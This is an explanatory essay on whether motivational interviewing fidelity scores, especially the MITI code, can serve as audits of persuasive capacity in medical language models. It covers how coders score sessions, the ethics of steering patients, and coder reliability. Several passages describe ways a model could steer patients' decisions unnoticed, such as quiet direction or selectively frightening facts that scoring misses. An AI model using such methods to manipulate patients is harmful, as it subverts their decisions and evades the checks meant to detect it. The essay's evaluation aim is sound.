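# Motivational interviewing fidelity scores as a measure of persuasive capacity in medical language models

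## Motivational interviewing and the case for treating it as a test of persuasion

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a style of counselling for people who are ambivalent about changing a behaviour, such as drinking, smoking or not taking prescribed medication. The counsellor draws out the person's own reasons for changing instead of supplying them. Its founders, the psychologists William R. Miller and Stephen Rollnick, first used it for alcohol and other drug problems, and it has since spread to general medicine, dentistry, education and the prison and probation services. Miller and Rollnick (2023), in *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, define it as "a particular way of talking with people about change and growth" that strengthens their own motivation and commitment. They count more than 2,000 controlled trials involving MI.

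Researchers have built instruments that score how closely a counsellor follows motivational interviewing, and language models now earn high scores on them. Because the method is meant to change what people do, a high score looks like evidence that a model can steer people's decisions. The strength of that evidence matters to anyone who has to judge what influence an AI system could have over patients.

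### Where the method came from

MI grew out of a result Miller had not expected. He trained nine counsellors for a trial of behaviour therapy for problem drinking, and three supervisors then ranked them by the empathy they showed while delivering the treatment. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) reports that counsellor empathy explained two thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later and a quarter of it after two years. Nine counsellors is a small sample for a correlation, but the effect of the counsellor's style was far larger than the differences among the treatments the trial was designed to compare.

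Miller then spent a sabbatical in Bergen, Norway, where a group of young psychologists asked him to act out how he would respond to their clients. They kept stopping him to ask why he had said what he did, and his notes on those sessions became the first paper on MI, in 1983. Many addiction counsellors of the time confronted their clients and tried to break down their "denial". Miller's guiding rule was that the client, not the counsellor, should voice the arguments for change. He met Rollnick in 1989, and their first book followed in 1991. They later reduced the method's five principles to four, then replaced the principles with four "processes". Forsberg, Forsberg and Miller (2025), in *What’s wrong with motivational interviewing?*, accept that these changes leave some doubt about what the trials have tested.

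### One patient and her tablets

A 61-year-old woman with high blood pressure might take her tablets about four days in seven. They make her dizzy in the mornings, and she feels well without them, but her father died of a stroke. She wants both to take the tablets and to be rid of them, which counsellors call ambivalence.

A patient who is ambivalent about taking her daily tablets might say, "I know I should take them, after what happened to Dad, but they make me feel like an old woman." The first half is change talk, a statement in favour of the change goal, which here is taking the tablets every day. The second half is sustain talk, a statement in favour of leaving things as they are. According to Miller and Rollnick (2013), in *Conversations about Change*, ambivalent people mix the two all the time, often within one sentence. The labels depend on the goal, so if somebody wanted her to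 give up the tablets, her remark about feeling old would be the change talk.

Most doctors would respond to a patient who skips her blood pressure tablets by explaining what untreated high blood pressure does to the arteries. Miller and Rollnick call this urge to correct people the "righting reflex", and they expect it to backfire. The patient already knows the case for the tablets. When the doctor argues for them, she is likely to argue against them with a "yes, but", and since people tend to believe what they hear themselves say, she may leave more attached to skipping doses. Rollnick, Miller and Butler (2023), in *Good Practice*, call the same pattern the "persuasion trap" and list medication-taking among the problems for which a doctor can use motivational interviewing instead.

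A counsellor using MI relies on four conversational skills, which *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care* (Black and Forsberg, 2020) and many other sources describe in much the same way. Open questions invite the patient to elaborate: "What would be good about having your blood pressure under control?" draws out more than "Have you been taking your tablets?" Affirmations acknowledge a strength or an effort, such as keeping every appointment this year. Reflections restate what she has said. A simple reflection stays close to her words ("The tablets make you feel old"), while a complex one adds substantial meaning or emphasis: "You saw what a stroke did to your father, and you don't want your children to go through that with you." She never mentioned her children, so this is the counsellor's guess, which she can accept or correct. Summaries bring together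 several things she has said and repeat them to her.

In MI, the counsellor's choices about what to reflect and summarise favour change. Client-centred counselling, the older approach of Carl Rogers from which MI descends, also uses reflective listening, but *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* (Miller and Rollnick, 2009) explains that MI differs in being "consciously goal-oriented". The counsellor listens for change talk, asks for more of it and responds to it selectively. The counsellor also listens respectfully to sustain talk, but avoids seeking it out. Miller and Rollnick contrast this with the decisional balance, a table in which counsellor and client give equal attention to the pros and cons of changing. They recommend the table when a counsellor wants to avoid steering the client in any direction. A counsellor uses MI when they do intend to steer the client, and this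 is the most direct reason for thinking of it as a kind of persuasion.

For patients like this one, the method seems to do some good. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational interviewing intervention for the management of hypertension*, pooled 16 randomised trials. Systolic pressure, the upper of the two readings, fell by about 3 mmHg more with MI than with standard care. In the four trials that recorded medication-taking, the odds of taking the drugs as prescribed were about four times as high with MI, though the plausible range was 1.5 to 12. Results varied a good deal between trials, and there was no significant effect on blood pressure in those that ran for 12 months. The control patients received only their usual treatment, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the method and how much from the extra attention.

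### Two theories of how it works

Miller and Rollnick did not derive MI from a theory. Explanations came afterwards, and Miller and Rose arranged them into two hypotheses.

The technical hypothesis holds that competent use of the method increases the client's change talk and reduces sustain talk in the session, and that this shift leads to a change in behaviour. In the case of the tablets, the counsellor asks the client about her father, and she talks about why she wants to avoid a stroke. She then says something like "I'm going to start taking them with breakfast", and she does. In Miller and Rose's account, statements of desire, ability, reasons and need lead to statements of commitment, which precede the change in behaviour.

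The relational hypothesis is that empathy and partnership promote change by themselves, whether or not the counsellor chooses carefully which half of a client's sentence to reflect. On this view, a client who feels understood and not judged has less to defend and can look at her situation honestly.

Miller and Rose regard the technical and relational hypotheses as compatible, and most accounts of MI since then have kept both. But they have different implications for persuasion. If the technical hypothesis is right, the counsellor can steer the patient toward a chosen goal. If MI works mostly through the relationship, a good listener may help the patient decide about the tablets without much influence over what she decides. So far the technical hypothesis has fared better. *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* describes a meta-analysis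 that found mixed support for it and none for the relational hypothesis.

Miller and Rose themselves raise a further problem with the technical hypothesis, which is that change talk might signal change without causing it. They remark that chanting "I will change" a hundred times seems unlikely to make it so. Perhaps the conversation triggers a private decision that then produces both the talk and the new behaviour, much as an engagement ring reflects a decision the couple has already made. In that case, a counsellor who elicited more change talk without influencing the decision would not change the client's behaviour. Clients can also be insincere, and the woman with the tablets may say what she thinks her doctor would like to hear.

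### What a score measures, and what persuasion would require

Fidelity is how closely a conversation follows its intended method, whatever its effect. Miller and Rose knew of no reliable way to measure it in MI other than having trained coders rate samples of real practice, since counsellors' opinions of their own skill were unrelated to the coders' ratings. The Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) covers both counsellor and client, while the simpler Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) covers only the counsellor. *From Persuasion to Partnership* (Gates, Phythian and Britt, 2026) describes the MITI as the most widely used standard. The MITI's rules reward some kinds of influence and penalise others.

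A conversation can go well in one respect and badly in another. If a doctor asks open questions and reflects with skill, a coder may give the session top marks, but those marks measure only the doctor's method. The patient may then say that she will take her tablets every morning, but the transcript can't show whether she later takes them. She might say the same to a clumsy doctor, or say nothing of the kind and start taking the tablets the next day.

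Some chatbot studies measure fidelity separately from its effects on the client. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) tested a language model on 106 smokers. They coded the model's utterances for adherence to MI, calculated what share of the smokers' motivational statements favoured quitting, and a week later asked the smokers how confident they were of succeeding and whether they had tried to quit. Few studies measure behaviour. In *New Doc on the Block*, Karve, Calpey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 AI systems that delivered MI or parts of it. Six of the studies included a structured assessment of fidelity, and three reported substantial behaviour change.

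Persuasive capacity is a different kind of quantity from any of these. It is how far a system can move people's decisions towards a goal set for it, compared with what they would have decided otherwise. For a given goal one can write the size of the movement as a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(person chooses the goal after talking with the system) − P(person chooses the goal without that conversation)

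If 50 in 100 patients would have taken their tablets regularly anyway, and 65 in 100 do so after talking with the system, the effect is 15 percentage points. A counsellor whose patients had all made up their minds beforehand could hear nothing but change talk and have no effect, so measuring the effect requires a comparison group. The definition refers to a goal set for the system, so evidence about one goal covers only part of persuasive capacity. A system that can talk patients into taking tablets but not out of it has less persuasive capacity than one that can do both.

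### Why an auditor might reach for counselling scores

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building systems that know as little as possible about people. Writing in 2019 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Kumar and Garrabrant urged the field to prioritise what MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) called "approaches that work well in the absence of human models". A human model here is whatever a system has learned about how people think, what they want and how they behave. One attraction of this approach is that a system that has learned very little about people is less likely to find ways of manipulating them.

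A psychology-restricted system is an AI system built for scientific or medical work with as little knowledge as possible of how people think and how others influence them. Such a system might work out why a drug makes a 61-year-old woman dizzy and propose a better one, but not know how to persuade her to take it.

Someone would have to check that the restriction had worked. The most direct way would be to set the model a goal, let it talk to real patients, and compare their later decisions with those of similar patients who never spoke to it. That is slow and expensive, and if the goal is harmful, such as getting patients to stop a drug they need, no ethics committee should allow it. MI scores look more convenient. Coders need only transcripts, the scoring rules already exist, and the conversations are about health, the field the model was built for. The skills being scored also resemble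 the knowledge that the developers tried to remove. To make a good complex reflection about a patient's father, a speaker apparently has to notice what she only half said and guess why it troubles her.

The auditor who relies on such scores is making an argument, which one can set out in steps:

1. The model scores high on an instrument that measures fidelity to MI.
2. Speakers who score high elicit change talk from the people they talk to.
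3. Change talk leads to changed behaviour.
4. The skill transfers to any goal, including goals that do not serve the person.
5. Therefore the model can steer people's decisions.

The method's founders, Miller and Rollnick, have most to say about the premise about transfer. In their 2009 article, they insist that MI is not a way of tricking people, and that where someone has no motivation of their own for a change, MI "cannot manufacture it". When a diamond company advertised for a motivational interviewer to help it sell to customers, they replied in *Non-Ethical Practice of MI* that nobody should ever use the method to sell products or to benefit the provider. This prohibition leaves open whether MI would have helped sell the diamonds. In 2023, they acknowledged that people have used some of the skills in self-serving ways.

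Black and Forsberg reject the idea that MI works only where the goal fits the client's values. They argue that selectively reinforcing any utterance may influence behaviour, possibly by crowding out good reasons on the other side. Their examples include a bookmaker who uses MI to encourage a thrill-seeking customer to bet, and an oncologist who steers a patient towards another round of chemotherapy that she has good reason to refuse. The founders' condition is easier to meet when a client is ambivalent, because she already has motives on both sides. The woman with the tablets dislikes being dizzy and hates feeling old, so someone who wanted her to stop taking them could draw out those motives.

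An auditor of a psychology-restricted system would probably also want to read a low score as a sign that the restriction had held. That inference needs a premise missing from the list, that any system able to steer decisions would also score high on MI. But a model might steer the same patient's decision by giving her a frightening and accurate account of her drug's side effects, without asking her any questions.

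## How the MITI code scores a conversation and which kinds of influence it rewards

A coder using the MITI listens to a recorded conversation between a counsellor and a client and summarises the counsellor's side in fourteen numbers. Researchers use the numbers to check that the counsellors in a trial practised MI, and trainers use them to give feedback. The *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2014) sets out the rules.

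Before coding starts, someone tells the coder the change goal, and the coder writes it on the form. Moyers and colleagues point out that a wish to exercise more and eat less may be welcome in someone who is overweight but worrying in someone with anorexia. The goal must be a behaviour, such as "taking her blood pressure tablets every day" for the 61-year-old woman who takes them about four days in seven. "Becoming a better person" would not qualify, because coders could not agree on which remarks favour it.

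The coder then picks a 20-minute segment at random. Moyers and colleagues developed the code on segments of this length and found that coders' attention flagged on longer ones. The overall ratings are harder to make from less than ten minutes of talk, and for conversations of two to five minutes Moyers and colleagues suggest only counting behaviours. The manual recommends 20 minutes but doesn't require it. Gates and colleagues treat it as a minimum, which would exclude many medical consultations.

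### Four ratings of the whole conversation

The coder scores each global rating from 1 to 5, starting at 3 and moving up or down based on an overall impression of the segment. Two of the four ratings make up the technical score, and the other two make up the relational score.

Cultivating Change Talk measures how actively the counsellor encourages change talk, the client's own language in favour of the goal. Counsellors score a 1 if they ignore this language or supply the reasons for change themselves. They score a 3 if they often pick up on change talk but miss chances to encourage it, or if they give equal time to talk for and against change after the client has begun to lean towards it. A 5 requires a "marked and consistent effort to increase the depth, strength, or momentum" of the client's talk for change. Professionals who mostly give advice score low on this scale. Gates and colleagues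 describe a study of eight small-animal vets in simulated consultations about dental care, in which every recording scored a 1.

Softening Sustain Talk measures how far the counsellor avoids dwelling on the client's reasons against change, known as sustain talk. A counsellor who keeps asking what would be difficult about changing, and explores each answer, scores 1. A counsellor who gives more attention to sustain talk than to change talk, but sometimes shifts the focus, scores 3. A score of 5 requires steady effort to weaken the client's case for leaving things as they are. One technique is the double-sided reflection, which states both sides of the client's ambivalence and ends with the side that favours change: "The tablets make you feel old, and you don't want to go the way your father did."

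A counsellor who spent the session asking open questions about the woman's dizziness and skilfully reflecting her answers would still score low on Softening Sustain Talk, because the conversation would dwell on her reasons against change. Counsellors may attend to sustain talk to build rapport, but only for as long as they need to before turning the conversation towards change. Moyers and colleagues discuss a recording, the "Rounder tape", in which the counsellor's first twelve responses seem to acknowledge sustain talk and the client produces more of it. The counsellor softens it later, after the two have established a partnership, and the coder should judge the session as a whole.

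On Partnership, a counsellor scores 1 for acting as the expert for most of the conversation and 5 for sharing power so fully that the client's contributions substantially shape the session. On Empathy, a counsellor scores 1 for asking only for facts, 4 for understanding accurately but mostly what the client has put into words, and 5 for grasping what the client means but has not yet said. Warmth and sympathy don't count towards the Empathy score, so a rather cold counsellor who understands people well can still score 5.

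### Ten codes for what the counsellor says

The remaining ten numbers are counts. To produce them, the coder first divides the counsellor's speech into volleys, which are uninterrupted stretches that end when the client says something more than "yeah" or "right". Each complete thought within a volley is an utterance. The coder gives each utterance at most one code and uses each code no more than once per volley.

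| Code | What earns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving Information | Facts, feedback or professional opinion in a neutral tone | "High blood pressure raises the risk of a stroke." |
| Persuade | An overt attempt to change the client's mind or behaviour, or advice that does not acknowledge her freedom to refuse it | "You'd be far better off if you took them every day." |
| Persuade with Permission | The same, after the client has asked or agreed, or with words that leave her free to disregard it | "This may not suit you, but I'd try taking them at bedtime." |
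| Question | Any question, open or closed | "When do you usually take them?" |
| Simple Reflection | Returns the client's meaning with little added | "The tablets make you feel old." |
| Complex Reflection | Returns it with substantial added meaning or emphasis | "You don't want your children to go through that with you." |
| Affirm | Names a specific strength, effort or intention | "You've kept every appointment this year, even when you felt ill." |
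| Seeking Collaboration | Shares power, or asks for permission or for the client's view | "Would it be all right if we talked about your tablets?" |
| Emphasizing Autonomy | Places the decision with the client | "Whether you take them is up to you." |
| Confront | Disagrees, corrects, blames, shames or warns | "You knew the risk and you skipped them anyway?" |

The coder records only one reflection code per volley, however many reflections it contains, so a counsellor cannot raise the count by making several in one turn. The code is complex if any of the reflections is complex. The coder assigns no code to greetings, "okay", remarks about what will happen next or general praise such as "You did great!"

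If coders can't tell whether a reflection is simple or complex, they record it as simple. If they can't choose between Persuade and Giving Information, they record Giving Information. Moyers and colleagues adopted this second rule to set a fairly high threshold for calling something persuasion.

### Summary scores and thresholds

From the fourteen numbers the coder computes six summary scores. Moyers and colleagues suggest levels of "fair" and "good" practice for four of them.

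| Summary score | Formula | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | (Cultivating Change Talk + Softening Sustain Talk) / 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Relational | (Partnership + Empathy) / 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Complex reflections | Complex Reflections / all reflections | 40% | 50% |
| Reflections to questions | All reflections / Questions | 1:1 | 2:1 |
| Total MI-adherent | Seeking Collaboration + Affirm + Emphasizing Autonomy | none | none |
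| Total MI non-adherent | Persuade + Confront | none | none |

Giving Information and Persuade with Permission appear in none of these formulas.

Moyers and colleagues write that the thresholds rest on expert opinion and "currently lack normative or other validity data to support them". In a list of frequently asked questions, they add that they judged the evidence good enough to keep two thresholds from earlier versions, for complex reflections and for the ratio of reflections to questions. In the same answer, they describe the relational threshold as higher than the technical one at both levels, although their table gives 4 for both at the "good" level. They set no thresholds for the adherent and non-adherent totals because they had no data, and they asked researchers to report all the scores so that these thresholds could be set later.

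Researchers still use the MITI cut points unchanged. *Virtual Standardized Patients vs Academic Training for Learning Motivational Interviewing Skills*, a randomised trial in the US military and the Department of Veterans Affairs, used the MITI as its primary outcome and noted that the cut points came from expert opinion. They are hard to reach, at least for people. Gates and colleagues report that after a six-month course with 36 hours of workshops, only 29% of 38 Swedish dairy vets reached moderate competence. They also cite several studies in which clients responded as MI theory predicts even though their practitioners fell short of the cut points, so a counsellor who scores below them may still have the intended effect.

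### One conversation, scored three times

An invented conversation with the woman who skips her tablets shows how the rules combine. The change goal is for her to take the tablets every day. Slashes separate the counsellor's utterances.

| What she has just said | The counsellor's reply | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| (Start of the conversation) | "Thanks for coming in. / Would it be all right if we talked about your blood pressure tablets?" | No code / Seeking Collaboration |
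| "Fine. I know I should take them, after what happened to Dad, but they make me feel like an old woman." | "They make you feel old. / You saw what a stroke did to your father, and you don't want your children to go through that with you. / What worries you most about your blood pressure?" | One Complex Reflection for the first two utterances / Question |
| "I lie awake some nights wondering if I'm next. But the tablets make me so dizzy in the mornings that I have to hold on to the sink." | "You'd give a lot to sleep without that fear. / I have an idea about the dizziness, if you'd like to hear it." | Complex Reflection / Seeking Collaboration |
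| "Go on." | "You could try taking them at bedtime, though it may not suit you. / How would that fit in with your evenings?" | Persuade with Permission / Seeking Collaboration |
| "I could keep them by my toothbrush. I did take them every day in March, when my daughter was staying." | "You kept that up for a whole month, dizzy or not. / What helped?" | Affirm / Question |
| "She asked me about them every morning, and I didn't want to let her down. I could get her to ring me." | "You didn't want to let her down. / Whether you ask her to ring is up to you." | Simple Reflection / Emphasizing Autonomy |

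The counsellor makes three reflections, two of them complex, and asks two questions, so 67% of the reflections are complex and the ratio of reflections to questions is 1.5 to 1. The adherent total is five (three Seeking Collaboration, one Affirm, one Emphasizing Autonomy) and the non-adherent total is zero. An exchange this short would not normally get global ratings, but suppose the rest of the 20 minutes went the same way and the coder gave a 4 on all four scales. The technical and relational scores would then both be 4.

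Suppose the counsellor had instead argued openly when she said she felt like an old woman: "Your father died of a stroke, so it's very likely you'll have one too. / You know that, and you still skip them three days a week?" Going by similar examples in the manual, the first utterance is Persuade and the second is Confront. Her next remark, about lying awake, would follow just as naturally, so the rest of the conversation can stay the same.

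A third version keeps the original wording and changes only the goal on the coder's form, to stopping the tablets. Her fear of a stroke now counts as sustain talk, and the counsellor has spent the session encouraging it.

| | Original | One turn of open argument | Original, with the goal reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivating Change Talk | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Softening Sustain Talk | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Technical | 4 (good) | 3.5 (fair) | 1.5 (below fair) |
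| Partnership | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Empathy | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Relational | 4 (good) | 3.5 (fair) | 4 (good) |
| Complex reflections | 2 of 3, 67% (good) | 1 of 2, 50% (good) | 2 of 3, 67% (good) |
| Reflections to questions | 3:2 (fair) | 2:1 (good) | 3:2 (fair) |
| Total MI-adherent | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total MI non-adherent | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The global ratings here depend on judgement, and another coder might differ by a point. The counts follow from the rules. Oddly, replacing a question with an argument, which MI trainers would call a serious lapse, raises the ratio of reflections to questions from fair to good and leaves the share of complex reflections at the "good" level. The lapse shows up only in the non-adherent total, which has no threshold, and in any points the coder takes off the global ratings.

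Reversing the goal changes none of the counts. A counsellor who reflects often and asks few questions gets the same reflection-to-question ratio whether the conversation pushes the woman towards her tablets or away from them. Only the technical ratings depend on the direction, so they are the part of the MITI most likely to measure steering. The scoring doesn't require the goal to be good for the client. If the counsellor had worked just as hard to draw out the woman's concerns about dizziness and feeling old, a coder whose form listed "stopping the tablets" as the goal would have had to give high technical ratings.

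### Open persuasion and quiet direction

Open argument counts against a counsellor in the MITI, but small changes of wording can keep the same recommendation from being counted that way. Moyers and colleagues give three versions of a remark about cardiac rehabilitation, all of which tell the patient much the same thing about the counsellor's opinion. Telling her that it is the best choice "for you" is coded as Persuade. Saying that it is the best choice for most people in her situation is coded as Giving Information. If the counsellor recommends it to her personally and then asks what she thinks of it as an option, the codes are Persuade with Permission and Seeking Collaboration, and the second code adds a point to the adherent total.

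Once a client has agreed to hear advice on a topic, the counsellor can keep giving it for several minutes without asking again, unless the counsellor changes the subject or becomes more directive. If one utterance contains persuasion both with and without permission, the coder records only the persuasion with permission. Moyers and colleagues rely on the Partnership rating to deal with abuses, such as a counsellor who asks permission in a perfunctory tone or doesn't wait for the answer.

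Influence through the choice of facts is even harder to detect. Coders classify a frightening but accurate account of a drug's side effects, given in a neutral tone, as Giving Information, which doesn't count toward any summary score. The manual's definition of persuasion includes biased information, but a coder who hears only the recording may be unable to tell which facts the counsellor left out.

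A counsellor has to exert subtler influence to reach the top technical ratings. One of the manual's examples of a 5 on Cultivating Change Talk is a counsellor who, over a series of exchanges, "shapes the client's language in favor of change". According to Gates and colleagues, a counsellor who always puts the two halves of a double-sided reflection in the same order may also shift the client's focus without either of them intending it.

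Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, expects this to change behaviour because people tend to believe what they hear themselves say. He traces this idea to Leon Festinger's work on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs, and to Daryl Bem's theory that people infer their own attitudes from what they say and do. But the effect doesn't occur under obvious coercion. Someone who promises to change at gunpoint doesn't come to believe the promise. If Miller is right, the penalty for open argument complements the reward for quiet direction, since visible pressure would undermine the less visible kind.

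Researchers in self-determination theory, which holds that people sustain the changes they feel they have freely chosen, are less confident that change talk means what it seems to. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* observes that controlling forces can also produce change talk, as when guilt leads a smoker to talk about quitting. *Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing* warns that practitioners who push patients to produce more change talk will probably get worse results. MITI scores can't settle this, because they measure the counsellor's effort to produce change talk and are based on the assumption that it is valuable.

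### High ratings without an effect, and low ratings without a fault

Moyers and colleagues tell coders not to penalise counsellors whose clients offer no change talk or don't respond to attempts to evoke it. This is fair to trainees, who would otherwise lose marks for being assigned an unresponsive client, but it also means that a counsellor can get a 5 on Cultivating Change Talk without having any effect on the client. In the invented conversation, the counsellor's effort would deserve the same rating whether the woman ended by saying "I'll start tonight" or "I'll think about it".

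The client's behaviour still affects the score. When no sustain talk occurs, the coder can't know whether the counsellor skilfully avoided provoking it or the client had none to offer. Moyers and colleagues tell coders to give the counsellor the benefit of the doubt, and accept that this will sometimes produce "dubiously high ratings" on Softening Sustain Talk. They also tell coders to consider the pattern and momentum of the client's language when rating that scale. An agreeable client can therefore make a counsellor look more skilful, which matters when the clients are actors or simulations.

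Moyers and colleagues also say that the MITI is of limited value when the clinician is in equipoise, meaning that they have deliberately chosen not to influence the client towards a particular goal. For a related reason, they advise against coding with "making a decision" as the goal. If the goal is to decide about smoking, "I hate being so wishy-washy" counts as change talk, but "I need to quit smoking" does not. Nobody had tested whether coders could apply that distinction. A neutral counsellor who draws out both sides equally will get a low rating for Softening Sustain Talk, even if neutrality was the right choice. The relational ratings and behaviour counts remain usable.

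Miller thinks counsellors should decide consciously when to be neutral. He would stay neutral about a client's decision whether to have children, but would steer a man who injects heroin mixed with methamphetamine. For other cases, he borrows a test from Theresa Moyers, the MITI's first author, which is whether a waitress whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary would be content for the counsellor to have no opinion. He provisionally concludes that counselling isn't distinctively MI until there is a goal and the counsellor is "strategically moving toward it". *Splitting Hairs or Parsing Concepts, Fuzzy Thinking or Fuzzy Categories* (2012) objects that no definition of MI has ever required the clinician to identify a specific behavioural goal.

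Neutrality may take more skill than steering. *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care* (Black and Helgason, 2018) compares neutral counselling to walking a tightrope and directional counselling to crossing a shallow stream on stepping stones, where a slip means only wet feet. Even Carl Rogers seems not to have stayed neutral. Miller cites a 1966 analysis of Rogers's transcripts which found that he responded more favourably to some kinds of client statement than to others, though he denied doing so. A low technical score can therefore mean that a counsellor is unable to steer or has skilfully avoided it.

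### The older code that includes the client

A researcher who also wants to code what the client said in response can use the older Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), which dates from 1997. Miller, Moyers and colleagues (2008), in *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)*, recommend that coders go through the recording three times: once for global ratings on a seven-point scale, once for the counsellor's behaviour and once for the client's. Counsellor behaviour has 15 main categories, with separate codes for advising, directing, warning and raising a concern. The client's statements for and against change have their own codes. The manual separates commitment ("I will") from other change talk because research by Paul Amrhein, one of the manual's authors, had found that only commitment predicted behaviour directly. Miller and colleagues found that coders typically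 need 40 hours of training before they agree well enough with one another. *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills* reports that the original MISC had more than 30 variables and that the MITI came out of a search for something simpler.

In the MISC manual, Miller and colleagues also warn that, as with all their coding systems, nobody should code client language from a transcript alone, because too much information is lost without the tone, inflection and pace of the voice. MITI coders also need tone to tell whether "So you skipped them this weekend" is a reflection or a rebuke, but a text chatbot has no voice for them to hear.

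### Whether this kind of steering is manipulation

MI shapes what people say in order to change what they do, so critics can accuse it of manipulation. Its defenders reply that MI is more than a set of techniques. Miller and Rollnick describe a "spirit" that includes partnership, in which counsellor and client are both experts, and compassion, which commits the counsellor to the client's welfare and forbids using MI out of self-interest. *Training medical students in motivational interviewing using a blended learning approach* defends MI by its goal, which is to help patients identify changes that they themselves find desirable, not to convince them of the doctor's view. Defenders also rely on the founders' claim that MI can't create a motive that the client lacks.

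Black and Helgason define manipulation as intentional conduct that infringes a person's autonomy by subverting and insulting their powers of decision. By this definition, MI might manipulate clients by crowding out good reasons against an option, so that they never properly weigh them. In the invented conversation, for example, the dizziness could be a reason to change the drug, and a doctor ought to look into it. But a counsellor aiming for a 5 on Softening Sustain Talk has an incentive to get past it quickly.

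MI often fails even when proficient counsellors use it, as one would expect if it worked only on motives that people already had. Black and Helgason grant that this gives the defenders some support. But even if some clients were not manipulated, others may have been, and to tell whether a particular client was, one would need to know what that client valued before the conversation. Advertising, similarly, can manipulate some people even though it fails with most who see it.

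Critics also doubt that counsellors can use the spirit of MI to decide which goals are acceptable. In their chapter on HIV care, Black and Forsberg argue that compassion guarantees only good intentions, and that a well-meaning practitioner can be wrong about what is best for a client. Respect for autonomy doesn't solve this problem, because it can conflict with compassion. If a patient refuses a treatment that would benefit her, compassion is a reason to steer her towards it, but respect for autonomy is a reason to leave her alone.

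Black and Forsberg do not conclude that people should stop using MI, which may still be better than the alternatives. They think the benefits of HIV drugs to the patient and to others justify some risk of manipulation. They also suggest that it might be permissible to steer a patient towards stopping the drugs for a time if she is firmly opposed to taking them regularly, because a patient who takes them only now and then may develop a resistant infection.

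The dispute is sharper when someone other than the client stands to gain. Miller and Rollnick's examples of unethical use include filling private treatment beds and getting people to consent to research. Asking a bereaved family for a relative's organs resembles the research case, since the benefit goes to a stranger. Black and Forsberg (2014), in *Would it be ethical to use motivational interviewing to increase family consent*, expect that MI could raise consent rates modestly. They concede that they can't guarantee it would never be manipulative, but still judge it permissible and propose trials in countries where the public widely supports donation. Their argument assumes that MI can move people towards a goal that an outsider has chosen, for an outsider's benefit.

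Gates and colleagues note that some vets earn more when they generate more revenue, which gives them a reason to steer owners towards costly treatment. They regard the spirit of MI as the main safeguard and warn that MI skills used without it can become a sophisticated form of manipulation. Earlier versions of the MITI had a rating for spirit, but Moyers and colleagues dropped it from version 4. They kept ratings for partnership and for evoking the client's own reasons, but no rating covers compassion. A vet who skilfully talked an owner into an unnecessary operation for the fee could therefore meet every threshold for "good".

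Black and Helgason would allow directional MI if counsellors disclose their aims and methods and get the client's consent, though they are not certain that consent would excuse every manipulation. The MITI covers part of this condition, because a counsellor can't get a high rating for Cultivating Change Talk unless the change goal is obvious in the session. But none of the ten codes records whether the counsellor has explained the method or told the client that some of her reasons will get more attention than others.

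## Reliability of human and automated coders

Two trained people can apply the MITI to the same recording and give it different scores. When an auditor compares two language models by their fidelity scores, part of the difference may therefore come from the coders. Many coders are now language models, which are cheap and fast but also make errors.

### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two coders agree. It misleads when a behaviour is rare, because coders who hardly ever use a code will agree on most items by leaving it blank. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect if each coder used the code as often as before but applied it at random:

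kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Cardozo, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention*, had two people code the same 72 counsellor messages. For complex reflections, their published totals imply this table:

| | Coder 2: complex reflection | Coder 2: something else |
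|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: complex reflection | 2 | 2 |
| Coder 1: something else | 1 | 67 |

The coders agreed on 69 of the 72 messages, or 95.8%. Chance agreement is (4/72 × 3/72) + (68/72 × 69/72), or 90.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.958 − 0.907) / (1 − 0.907), or 0.55. A language model that coded the same messages found no complex reflections. It also agreed with the second coder on 95.8% of messages, but its kappa was 0, because answering "no" every time produces only the agreement expected by chance.

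Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more coders, and weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements on an ordered scale less than large ones. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial".

For global ratings and counts, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between sessions:

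ICC = variance between sessions / (variance between sessions + variance between coders + residual error)

The ICC for the average of several coders' scores is higher than the ICC for a single coder. Some versions of the ICC also leave out the variance between coders, so two coders can have a perfect ICC even if one always scores a point higher than the other.

### Where human coders disagree

Human coders agree most on behaviours they can recognise from the wording. In *Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention*, two raters used an older version of the MITI on recordings of weight-loss advisers. Their ICC was 0.86 for giving information and 0.83 for simple reflections, but only 0.63 for complex reflections. It was 0.37 for behaviour that goes against MI, where one rater counted 8.2 instances per session and the other 4.8.

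The global ratings were less reliable. Evocation, the rating for drawing out the client's own reasons, had an ICC of 0.34, and collaboration had 0.37. The sample was small, so the true value for evocation could have been anywhere from below zero to 0.73. Direction, which measured how closely the adviser kept to the target behaviour, did well with an ICC of 0.83, but version 4 of the MITI no longer includes it.

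Another trial, *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings*, dropped all five global ratings because raters agreed too little on them, and kept only the counts. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026), the two coders agreed well on most of the MITI but less well on rare codes such as Seeking Collaboration.

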